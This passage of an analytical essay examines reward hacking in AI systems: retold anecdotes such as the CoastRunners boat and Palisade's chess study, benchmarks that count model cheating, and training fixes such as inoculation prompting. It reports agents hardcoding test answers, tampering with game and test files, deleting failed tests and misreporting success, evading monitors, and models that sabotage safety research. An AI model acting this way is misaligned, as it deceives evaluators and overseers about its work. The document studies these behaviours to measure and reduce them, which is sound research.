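The story of the boat that went in circles has changed much less. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play a racing game called CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress toward the finish. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

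Krakovna and colleagues repeat this accurately, except that they say the agent "was given a shaping reward" for hitting the targets. A shaping reward is an extra reward that designers add to guide learning, like the one for grasping the Lego brick. Clark and Amodei describe using the score that came with the game. The change makes it look as if the designers had tinkered clumsily with the reward, when they had trusted a score that somebody else made for human players. Trusting an existing score is an easier mistake to make, and probably a more worrying one.

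In MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the boat "speeds in circles collecting powerups" instead of finishing the race. This short summary is fair, but it leaves out that the boat timed its laps and beat human scores. Without those details, the boat seems stupid instead of rather skillful.

Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) asks students what the boat story implies for autonomous vehicles and robotics. The AI Incident Database lists the incident as an unintentional failure that occurred after deployment, although OpenAI was only running an experiment in a video game.

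### An instruction to win at chess

People mostly agree about what the models did in Palisade Research's chess study, but they disagree about what the researchers had asked for. Palisade told the models to win, and o1-preview sometimes tampered with the game instead of outplaying Stockfish. Palisade's paper, *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, often cheated without further encouragement. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. Shortening this to "AI cheats at chess" leaves out the difference between the two groups of models.

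o1-preview arguably did what Palisade asked, since it was told to win and had access to the files that ran the game. But "win" in a game normally means "win by the rules". Someone told to win a pie-eating contest knows not to hide pies under the table, even if nobody mentions it. That seems the better reading for chess, whose rules any of these models could recite. Still, the instruction might reasonably have been less clear to a model used mostly for programming, where editing files is often the job.

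*Principled interpretability of reward hacking*, a follow-up by other researchers, accepts that ambiguous instructions could innocently explain some apparent misbehavior. It tests three newer models, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, on chess and a larger version of tic-tac-toe. The tic-tac-toe prompt tells the model to get "the highest score you can in the official game" and to learn the game by reading the program that runs it. The model gains 10 points for a win and loses one for a draw or defeat. It can also trade a fixed number of points for a hint that gives the best next move.

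The researchers ran each model 20 times at each price. When hints were cheap, the models were more likely to buy one than to cheat, and as the price rose they shifted toward cheating. They almost never bought a hint at 11 points, when a win with one hint would leave them with 10 − 11 = −1 points, the same as a loss. Some of the cheating in the original study may therefore have depended on there being no honest way to win. The models sometimes cheated even when there was one, so this can't be the whole explanation.

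This doesn't settle whether the models misunderstood the instruction, because cheating also avoids the penalty for a hint and so leads to a higher score. Adding a sentence that forbids changing the game's files would be a better test. If a model then stopped cheating, ambiguity would be a good explanation for its earlier behavior, as it was for Claude and the airline ticket, but it wouldn't excuse a model that continued.

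The results would also be easy to garble in a retelling. The follow-up measures

runs with a hint / (runs with a hint + runs with cheating),

which leaves out runs where the model did neither. Suppose a model buys a hint in four of 20 runs, cheats in four and plays honestly without a hint in the other 12. (These numbers are invented.) The ratio is 0.5, and a hurried reader might report that the model cheats half of the time. It actually cheats in 20% of runs.

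### Which details survive

In *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied how stories change as they are retold. He had one person read a story and write it down from memory, then gave that version to a second person, and so on. His most famous example was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale about a young man who joins a war party and later learns that his companions were ghosts. As English readers reproduced it, the story became shorter and more conventional. They turned canoes into boats and dropped or explained away parts that seemed strange to them.

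More recent experiments help explain what people keep. In *The Amplification of Risk in Experimental Diffusion Chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) had chains of ten people pass on information about triclosan, a disinfectant used in soaps. The messages became shorter, less accurate and increasingly different between chains. People passed on impressions of triclosan's danger more reliably than facts about it, partly because they adjusted the message to fit what they already believed. In *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* (2018), Breithaupt and colleagues found that people retelling stories preserved the degree of surprise even when they dropped or changed the event that caused it.

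The tank story fits this finding well. Tellers replaced the weather with shadows, film or fuzzy photographs, but they always kept the moment when somebody discovers what the network has learned. Nearly every version of the GPT-4 story kept the lie, but the debit card and the researcher who did the typing disappeared. Those details made the behavior less surprising, so a teller who wants to astonish an audience has no use for them, but someone judging whether GPT-4 was ingenious needs them.

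A retelling can keep the surprising part of a story but change who was responsible for it. Harari credited GPT-4 with an idea that came from the researchers. Futurism made the opposite error, attributing one of GPT-4's ideas to the researchers. This is a reason to doubt that retelling always makes AI look more cunning. Bartlett's readers simplified toward what was familiar to them, and people who write about AI know at least two plots, one in which a machine outwits its makers and another in which a company exaggerates what its machine can do.

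Participants in Bartlett's experiments had to rely on memory, while a journalist retelling a story can usually look up the source. The boat story may have changed so little because OpenAI's account is short, public and signed. The tank story had no source to check it against. But a public source helps only if people read it, as the husky story shows.

### Whether a false story can teach a real lesson

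Neil Fraser, who published a version of the tank story in 1998, admitted that it might be apocryphal but said "it doesn't really matter", because the story illustrates a real problem with neural networks. Hamilton defended his drone story in much the same way.

The problem behind these stories is real. Researchers call it shortcut learning, which means that a model relies on something that predicts the right answer in its training data but has little to do with the task. Ribeiro and colleagues' paper contains a case that nobody set up on purpose. They trained a classifier to tell Christian from atheist messages in a standard collection of online discussions. It was right 94.0% of the time on other messages from the same collection but only 57.3% of the time on ordinary religious and atheist websites, where guessing would get about 50%. The collection contained clues, such as the names of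 people who posted, that were useless anywhere else. After the researchers removed many of those clues, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the original collection but rose to 69.0% on the websites.

Gwern lists several more examples. Competitors building classifiers to identify fish found that the boat in the photograph predicted the species. In another study, an older kind of image classifier recognized horses by a copyright watermark, although a neural network trained for the same task used the horses themselves. Shortcuts don't always ruin a model. When researchers tested a car classifier on pictures from a different collection, its accuracy fell from 57% to 36%, a large drop but far from a complete failure.

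An invented story can explain how a shortcut works about as well as a true one, but it isn't evidence that shortcuts occur. Many people who shared Hamilton's story thought it described a real event, and the radio station called it an "incident". Such a story can still lower people's opinion of other AI systems, as the story about Ezal did, and a correction may not reach everyone who heard it.

Gwern also thinks the tank story encourages complacency by making neural networks look like toys whose failures are funny and easy to diagnose. He argues that people who develop methods like LIME need real failures to test them on. He considers badly chosen objectives, like the score in CoastRunners, a more serious danger because collecting better data doesn't fix them. He adds that such a mistake looks obvious "only in hindsight".

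His claim that shortcuts are not a particularly common problem is weaker. It rests mostly on the success of neural networks in many settings, and a network can be useful while still relying on a few shortcuts. The disagreement is about how often shortcuts cause trouble, and the tank story isn't evidence for either side because, even if it were true, it would be only one case.

A better story comes from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose group was building a classifier for 54 kinds of insects kept in vials of alcohol. Student workers photographed the insects one box, and so one kind, at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, in different patterns on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well until a map of the parts of the image it was using showed that it relied on the bubbles instead of the insects. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the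 book (even if it was apocryphal)". He already knew the tank story, which raises a doubt about how much such stories teach.

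## Counting exploits, and how the labeling rule changes the count

Several groups have measured how often language models exploit gaps in their tasks by labeling whole sets of runs instead of collecting striking ones. The rates they report range from 0% to more than 60%. This spread comes partly from real differences between models and partly from the tasks each group chose, what it counted as cheating, and who or what applied the label.

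### The evaluator's intent

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests advanced AI models. CAISI's definition of cheating, which NIST published on a web page in November 2025, covers any solution that gets around what the evaluator intended the task to measure. A solution can be cheating even if it breaks no explicit rule in the model's instructions, and regardless of whether the model understood, or should have understood, that nobody wanted it.

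The definition makes sense if you think of a test as a measuring instrument. Suppose a company wants to know whether a model can find security flaws, and the model downloads a list of the flaws in the test software. Its score no longer predicts how it will do on unexamined software, whether it meant to deceive anyone or thought downloads were allowed. NIST adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair, because models that stick to the intended method get lower scores.

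Other evaluators care more about what the model knows. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, stresses that models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code even though they showed awareness that users didn't want this. When asked, the models disavowed such methods. This awareness matters to someone deciding whether to trust a model, and CAISI treats it as a separate and important issue.

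CAISI's definition makes counting easier because nobody has to work out a machine's state of mind. But meeting the definition doesn't justify much blame, since a student who sees the exam questions by accident has spoiled the exam without doing anything dishonest. The definition also depends on the evaluator having a settled intention, but people revised the airline benchmark's answer key only after Claude had found the upgrade.

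### Tasks with no honest way to pass

ImpossibleBench, which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built in 2025, avoids most arguments about intent. The researchers took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the task description or one another. For example, the description might ask for a program that adds two numbers, while a test requires 2 and 2 to make 5. An agent that passes every test must have violated the task, so nobody has to read its code to label it.

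According to NIST, some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. But the rates vary a lot within the benchmark. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) cites rates of about 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4 on the version made from programming contest problems.

An agent given an impossible task can only fail or break the rules. As in Palisade's chess games, some of the cheating may depend on there being no honest way to succeed. Some of the violations are also fairly innocent. Gabor and colleagues point out that many involved correcting a wrong test. The agents were told not to modify the tests, so they did break a rule, but without that instruction a user might well have thanked them. A failing score also doesn't prove that an agent was honest, since it may have tried to cheat and failed.

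Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, also builds the label into the task. He plants loopholes in command-line tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, because human inspectors and LLM judges can both be unreliable. This should give dependable counts of how often agents use the planted loopholes, though an agent may still find one that nobody planted.

### How well EvilGenie's detectors agree

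The benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, EvilGenie, mostly uses problems that an agent can solve honestly. They took 154 hard contest problems and gave each agent a folder containing the problem, some tests and the script that runs them. The agent could read and edit everything in the folder. They looked for reward hacking in three ways:

- **Hidden tests.** They held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agent. A program that merely recites the answers to the visible tests should fail these.
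- **File monitoring.** They checked whether the agent had edited or deleted the test files.
- **LLM judges.** A language model read the problem and the finished program, then classified the program as reward hacking, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt.

A heuristic here is a program that works for many inputs without solving the problem in general. One of Claude's programs did the full calculation for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger, on the assumption that 0 was usually right.

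People then reviewed 27 suspicious runs. On the 145 problems with clear instructions and correct tests, they confirmed four cases of reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Several models were also tested as judges. GPT-5 caught all four cases but wrongly flagged one other run. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed all four.

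Gabor and colleagues call the LLM judges "highly effective", but four cases are too few to establish that. A judge that catches only 80% of cheats would still catch all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The reviewers also checked only some of the runs that no method had flagged, so a cheat that fooled every detector would probably have passed as honest.

The other nine problems were ambiguous. One asks for a pair of whole numbers that meet certain conditions. For one input, any pair of the form (A, 1) is correct, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). An agent can hardly pass without copying that number from the test file, and the copied answer is mathematically correct. Codex hardcoded answers on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Google's Gemini CLI on two.

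The judges did much worse on these problems. The reviewers counted seven runs by Codex and Claude Code as reward hacking. GPT-5 missed two of them and wrongly flagged two other runs. In both misses, the test's expected answer was wrong and the program deliberately matched it. GPT-5 hadn't seen the tests, so the odd output looked like an unintentional mistake. Its false alarms included a program that calculated the right answer and then printed it with the number of decimals the test required.

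The judges and the reviewers therefore agreed where the label was fairly obvious and disagreed more on the kind of case people argue about. High agreement on clear cases is a poor reason to trust a judge on borderline ones. Larger programs may also be harder to judge. Gabor and colleagues note that the ImpossibleBench researchers found LLM judges substantially less accurate on repairs to real software than on contest problems.

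### One set of runs, three rates

Claude Code's 145 runs on the clear problems show how much the rule matters.

| Rule for calling a run cheating | Runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The program hardcodes answers to tests | 3 | 2.1% |
| The program passes every visible test but fails a hidden one | 6 | 4.1% |
| The program hardcodes answers or uses a heuristic | 33 | 22.8% |

The programs are the same under every rule, but the last rate is eleven times the first. Each rule is defensible. Hardcoding is the clearest kind of cheating, and the hidden tests need no human or LLM judgment. Someone who plans to use the program has good reason to count heuristics, because a program that guesses 0 will fail her just as a hardcoded one will. But a heuristic may be the agent's best effort at a problem it couldn't solve.

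The hidden tests also miss two of the three hardcoding runs. In those two, Claude wrote in answers to a few tests but still failed others that it could see. The six runs that the hidden tests do flag are one hardcoding run, three heuristics, and two honest programs that were too slow. Three other heuristic programs passed every test, visible and hidden. Since people reviewed only 27 runs by hand, across all the agents, an LLM judge alone must have decided many of the 30 heuristic labels in the last row.

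The labeling rule can change which agent looks worst. If any change to the test files counted as an offense, Gemini would have six in 145 runs, and Claude and Codex would have none. In five of the six, Gemini deleted the files after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it edited the testing script and removed the time limit, although its submitted program was correct and would have passed anyway.

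The rate also depends on the denominator. Six runs are 4.1% of 145, but 8.6% of the 70 runs that passed the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues tried to compare their figure with the 5% that Anthropic had published for the same model on the company's own tasks, but couldn't tell which kind of denominator Anthropic had used.

### Looking up a known fix

An audit by the company Cursor produced a much higher rate by counting cases where the model looked up an existing fix, which programmers do every day. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents repair bugs in real software. Developers have already fixed many of these bugs, and the fixes are often public. In 63% of its successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out.

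It usually found the repaired code on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. Less often, it searched the copy of the project on its own machine, which included a record of later changes. Another AI agent labeled each run after reading the problem and the full record of the run. Jain didn't show this auditor whether the run had passed. That is a sensible precaution against outcome bias, but the record often includes the results of tests that the first agent ran itself. He doesn't report checking the auditor's labels against human reviewers.

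Cursor has a commercial reason to cast doubt on public benchmark scores. It sells coding tools, trains a model for them, and has its own benchmark, built from private code, which the article recommends over public ones. But Cursor's own model lost more points than Opus 4.8 when Jain removed the record of later changes and blocked most internet access. Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

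The fall for Opus is surprisingly small. If the model could not have solved any of the problems whose fixes it retrieved, blocking retrieval should have cost it

0.63 × 87.1 ≈ 55 points,

and left it with a score of about 32%. It lost 14.1 points. Most of the time, then, it apparently looked up a fix that it could have produced without help. If one counted only successes that depended on retrieval, the rate would be roughly 14.1/87.1, or 16%, instead of 63%. Even that may be too high, because the stricter setup also cut the agent off from ordinary documentation.

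An engineer at work who has a bug in a popular program should check whether its maintainers have already fixed it, because their fix has had more testing than hers will and using it can save her time. In one run on a related benchmark, the agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in a program called jq, found that the installed version no longer had it, and inferred, as an experienced engineer would, that somebody had fixed it.

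SWE-bench Pro, however, is meant to predict how well a model will repair bugs that nobody has fixed yet. A retrieved fix is little evidence of that ability, so retrieving one is cheating by CAISI's definition, even though the ordinary setup left the web open. Jain accepts that a test's purpose determines what counts as cheating, and writes that in some tests broad access "may be part of the task". Since the purpose is fixed before the run, the label doesn't depend on the result.

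Other runs in the audit would be bad practice anywhere. One agent got hold of the hidden tests and hardcoded the error message they expected. An engineer who did that at work would have left the bug in place. A rate that combines such runs with ordinary lookups is a good measure of how far to trust the benchmark's scores, but a misleading guide to how the model would behave in a job.

### Wrongly flagged and missed

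Fixed rules can replace the judge, but they also mislabel some runs. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* logs every command an agent runs and every file it reads, then applies rules to the log. One of its tasks is to extract certain records from a large log file. OpenAI's o3 instead found an index that the grading software used and copied the answers from it. Reading anything in the index's folder triggers a rule, so the run counted as an exploit. It also counted as correct, because the benchmark scores correctness separately from exploits.

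To check the rules, the benchmark's author examined 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones. Three of the flags were wrong, all in cases where an agent had listed a folder's contents but never used what it found. He found no exploits among the unflagged runs. That sounds reassuring, but if 5.8% of all unflagged runs contained an exploit, a sample of 50 would still miss them all about one time in 20. The actual rate of exploits is

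(share flagged × share of flags that are right) + (share unflagged × share of those that are exploits).

The rules flagged 6.5% of runs on average, so the exploit rate could be as low as 0.065 × 0.94, or 6.1%, if they missed no exploits. Adding 5.8% of the unflagged runs would raise it to 11.5%. A small error rate among unflagged runs changes the total a lot because most runs are unflagged.

False alarms cause the opposite problem. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR found that 2.3% of GPT-5's runs involved reward hacking, and that an LLM judge wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs and missed 16.7% of the cheats. Applied to 1,000 runs, those figures give:

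- 23 runs with cheating, of which the judge flags about 19;
- 977 honest runs, of which it flags about 45.

About 70% of the flags would be wrong, and anyone who counted them without checking would report a rate of 6.4% instead of 2.3%. Checking the flags matters more as cheating becomes rarer. A judge subject to the Knobe effect could also wrongly flag more shortcuts when they caused harm.

### The latest rates

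Three sets of results from 2026 cover many of the best-known models.

| Source | What counts | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, May | Any of six kinds of exploit in data and programming tasks | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| UK AI Security Institute, July | Attempts to leave a task's scope or break its rules in hacking exercises | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
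| Gray Swan, December | Cheating to complete ordinary tasks | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

The May figures are for older models. The two Claude models with zeros did exploit the same loopholes on harder versions of the tasks, Sonnet 4.5 in 1.8% of runs and Opus 4.5 in 1.2%. The benchmark's author thinks models take shortcuts when honest work becomes much more complicated than cheating.

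In the July tests described in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. The tasks required hacking, but only of that system. An LLM monitor flagged any attempt to go outside the scope or break the rules, such as by attacking the computer that ran the test. AISI tried the monitor on known cases of cheating and describes the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds.

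AISI's definition, unlike CAISI's, includes actions "explicitly disallowed by the rules", but neither definition requires deceptive intent. When AISI asked the models about their attempts, fewer than half of the answers described the attempt as wrong, and some described it as allowed. AISI thinks some of these answers may have been genuine misunderstandings.

The figures for each model come from Constantin (2026), *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. That headline is correct if "cheated" means that a model tried at least once. But each model had 475 runs, and even a model that attempts to cheat in only 1% of runs would almost certainly try at least once in that many. The monitor found no attempt in 86% to 92% of the runs, depending on the model, which is more useful to know than whether a model ever tried.

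Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, made its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* public at the start of December. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the company tested each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent told to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using. Gray Swan counts this as cheating because it crosses a boundary, even though it doesn't fool a scorer.

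News coverage of the tracker emphasized that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than others, and those two companies hold the seven best places. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. But a recent release doesn't guarantee a low rate. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs, according to reports Gray Swan published in November, within a week of its report on GPT-6.2 Astra.

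The table's figures for OpenAI's models, 14.1% in July and 0.8% in December, also aren't comparable, because the tasks and definitions changed along with the models. Jain's audit even suggests an increase between versions, since blocking retrieval lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by less than one point and that of the newer Opus 4.8 by much more. AISI found no clear trend with capability and suspects that training methods matter more. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* supports this by comparing two DeepSeek models with the same initial training. The one whose later training relied on reinforcement learning exploited loopholes in 13.9% of runs, and the other in 0.6%.

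The choice of tasks can affect a single model's rate of reward hacking more than anything else. Gabor and colleagues report that METR found reward hacking in 30.4% of o3's runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. The rate also depends on the instructions and on what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told AI agents working in teams that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An average rate for such a network would depend mostly on how many agents had seen another agent cheat.

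### Whether the counts match the stories

Most of the models in these studies completed the great majority of their runs without any detected cheating, even though several of the tests gave them unusually good opportunities. Someone who knew only the famous anecdotes might expect AI systems to cheat whenever they can. MIRI's statement that modern AI agents "often cheat" is fair for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 on Gray Swan's tasks, and for Opus 4.8 if looking up a fix counts as cheating.

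Rates in ordinary use may be lower still. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organization Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the set. These figures are only a rough guide to exploit rates, because they leave out milder cases and neither behavior is quite the same as exploiting a loophole.

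Reward Hacking in the Wild's website, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, has 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents, which its creators gathered from public posts and have not verified. A forum post with the same title presents the collection as over three thousand examples of reward hacking. But the website's own LLM classifier puts only 217 of the reports (6.0%) in that category and labels far more of them "overeagerness". Without a denominator, neither count can be converted into a rate.

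The counts confirm that the behavior in the stories is real and not confined to one company. They give less support to the idea that it is ingenious. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the most common exploits were skipping or faking steps in a procedure (31%) and reading answers from files that the agent was not supposed to need (24%). Claude's hardcoding in EvilGenie often failed to pass the tests. People tend to retell the box surfing and the elbow walking, and are unlikely to retell a case where a program just prints 0.

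All of these studies count what trained language models do on their tasks. Most of the older anecdotes are about simulated evolution or reinforcement learning, where the search itself found the exploit. The new rates therefore don't measure how often such a search produces an exploit like the upturned brick.

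## Ways to label behavior without being swayed by the result

Developers train language models partly by rewarding some behavior and discouraging the rest. How they describe an exploit during training can change how the model behaves afterward, so a careless label can make the model worse as well as lead people to judge it unfairly.

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks where the models could cheat to pass. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but didn't develop the wider misbehavior. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a post on related experiments, lists two other measures that worked for Anthropic: preventing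 the cheating and giving the models varied safety training.

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction that permits or requests an unwanted behavior during training, then removes it before anyone uses the model. This likely works because cheating on request teaches the model only to follow instructions, not to disregard its users' wishes, as cheating against those wishes would.

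### What a label does in training

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail. All the models got hints about how to cheat. Some also got a sentence such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They ran the training five times for each version. By the end, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

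The researchers then combined ten measures of misbehavior, including how often a model framed a colleague for breaking the law. Models that had learned to cheat without the extra sentence became clearly worse. Those given the sentence scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. Both groups had information about the same loopholes, so the difference probably comes from how the instructions described those loopholes.

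Jose and Stastny also tried to make a model describe cheating favorably before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The training worked, and the model described reward hacking favorably even when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that hadn't been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 per run compared with 0.25 to 0.36. How a model describes an exploit is therefore a poor guide to how learning the exploit will change its behavior.

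Another replication didn't find that permission helped. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tested other open models at the UK AI Security Institute. On average, the models misbehaved most when the prompt asked them to hack. But most of the tests found little misbehavior and the error bars were wide, so this is weak evidence against the method.

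Inoculation can also reduce the cheating itself. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model only on programs that hardcoded the answer to a visible test. For some versions of the model, each training prompt asked for code that would work only on that test. When the request was left out at test time, these models cheated less and solved more problems than models trained on the same programs with ordinary prompts. Two of the four requests tested even produced models that solved more problems than the model before this training.

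*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) gives figures for larger models on a similar task. One version of inoculation in its results table mixes in some honest programs, and those programs probably account for part of the improvement.

| Model | Hardcoding without inoculation | Hardcoding with it | Hardcoding with it, when a user asks for the behavior again |
|---|---|---|---|
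| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3% | 4.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 80.1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 87.1% | 5.7% | 80.9% |

The last column shows that the models could still cheat when asked. Some of that is ordinary instruction-following, since the original Gemma hardcoded answers 96.9% of the time when asked. But the original Qwen did so only 31.5% of the time, so the training had taught it something that the request brought back. Africa and Holmes replaced the English request with an invented token that users can't type, which lowered Qwen's figure to 29.7%.

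Permission may not be what matters in these experiments. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the training prompt only told models that a loophole existed and how to use it. They exploited it nearly 100% of the time in training and almost never after the researchers removed the hint. Perhaps a model just ties a behavior to whatever words accompany it, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one about not writing C#, worked much worse than requests to cheat. Yet on a different task, just changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one prompt much less effective.

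Forbidding an exploit after a model has learned it may not help much. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model that had learned to rig its own tests did so in 49.8% of answers under its training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly prohibited it. Vaid also found that prohibition had little effect on AI agents that were given no further training. The experiments changed only the label on a teammate's cheat, and most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

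According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite work finding that it only partially protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. In November 2026, Booth reported in TIME on a new study of discouraging cheating by changing how developers train models (*Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior*).

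Permission in these experiments changes the specification, so a model that hardcodes an answer on request is doing what the developer asked rather than cheating. The developer has to give permission before the model acts. A reviewer who waits for the result before judging will reward some of the behavior she wants to prevent. If customers complain about 80% of shortcuts and she approves every repair that draws no complaint, she approves the other 20% of shortcuts, and the model learns from those approvals.

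### Three remedies for hindsight

Kneer and Skoczen tested three ways to reduce the influence of a result, using their story about the farmer who skipped flood protection:

- **Estimating first.** 175 people estimated the chance of a flood before they learned the ending, then answered all the questions.
- **Considering another ending.** In an experiment with 321 people, some read both possible endings before learning which one had happened, while others read only the real one.
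- **An expert's figure.** 169 people learned the ending and also read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5%.

The table gives the gap (d) between people who read about the deaths and people who read about the dry year. Two groups had no remedy, so the first column gives a range.

| Judgment | No remedy | Estimating first | Considering another ending | Expert's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
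| Objective probability | 0.55–0.66 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Reasons to expect no flood | 0.78–0.83 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Negligence | 0.60–0.61 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Blame | 0.70–0.94 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Punishment | 1.18–1.22 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Estimating first seems to reduce the ending's effect a little, but the reduction Kneer and Skoczen found was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. Considering another ending helped more, and its effects on judgments of negligence, punishment and the farmer's reasons are unlikely to be due to chance.

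Considering another ending looks about as good a remedy as the expert's figure, although Kneer and Skoczen conclude that the expert's figure worked best. The figure did work better for probability and blame, but considering another ending left smaller gaps in the other three judgments. In their story about the speeding driver, considering another ending also left no detectable gap in blame, while the expert's figure left one of 0.40. The test of the expert's figure was also weaker because the researchers compared its results with answers from an earlier experiment instead of a group recruited at the same time.

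Imagining a different outcome is also easier to apply to AI than asking an expert for a probability. Anyone can ask a reviewer to imagine that the robot's trick had been useful, but an expert seldom has good grounds for saying that training had a 5% chance of finding it. She could estimate the chance by repeating the training many times, but if she guesses after learning what happened, her guess may have the same bias it is supposed to correct. Kneer and Skoczen warn that expert testimony can be extremely suggestive.

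These remedies should help people judge designers, but they may do less for the choice between "creative" and "cheating", which is about the solution.

### Writing the rule before the run

A more direct approach is to write down, before the system runs, the intended outcome and which ways of reaching it are allowed or forbidden. Researchers who count exploits already use written rules, but even a clear rule can make the label depend on the result.

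*SimHack* (2026) and *The Persona Hierarchy Model* both use programming tasks with a loophole that lets the model write the function that checks its own work. A model can rig this check by making it pass whatever the program does. *SimHack* treats an attempt to rig the check as a hack even if the solution works, because the attempt shows an intent to hack. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* counts a rigged check only when the solution is wrong. The second rule is useful for counting the wrong programs that got through. The first is better for judging the model's conduct, because a model that rigs the check shouldn't get a better label for happening to solve the problem.

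Developers also have to decide whether to show the rule to the model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. The cheating that remained shifted from searching the web to probing the system that ran the test.

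Someone who wants honest work should therefore show the model the list. But if they want to learn what the model does when nobody has thought to forbid anything, they should give the list only to the people or models that apply the labels. Either way, the list settles disputes like the one over the airline's basic economy tickets only if it makes the policy's purpose clear, as Anthropic's rewording did.

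Nobody can list a route that nobody has imagined, and Kouremetis's results suggest that this is a real problem, since models moved to other routes when the instructions ruled out the usual ones. A general rule can cover some of the unlisted routes. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* tested such a rule. In its experiments, an automated search rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score, and a "sanitizer" then removes anything that encourages reward hacking. The researchers usually gave the sanitizer a description of the specific hack, but they also tried a generic definition that covered any strategy that raises the score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluation "rather than by genuinely doing the task well".

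The generic definition worked about as well as the specific one in two of the three settings. In the third, a word puzzle, it worked much less well. The definition of cheating was reasonable, but the sanitizer kept instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it had no information that every user asked the model to critique its own work.

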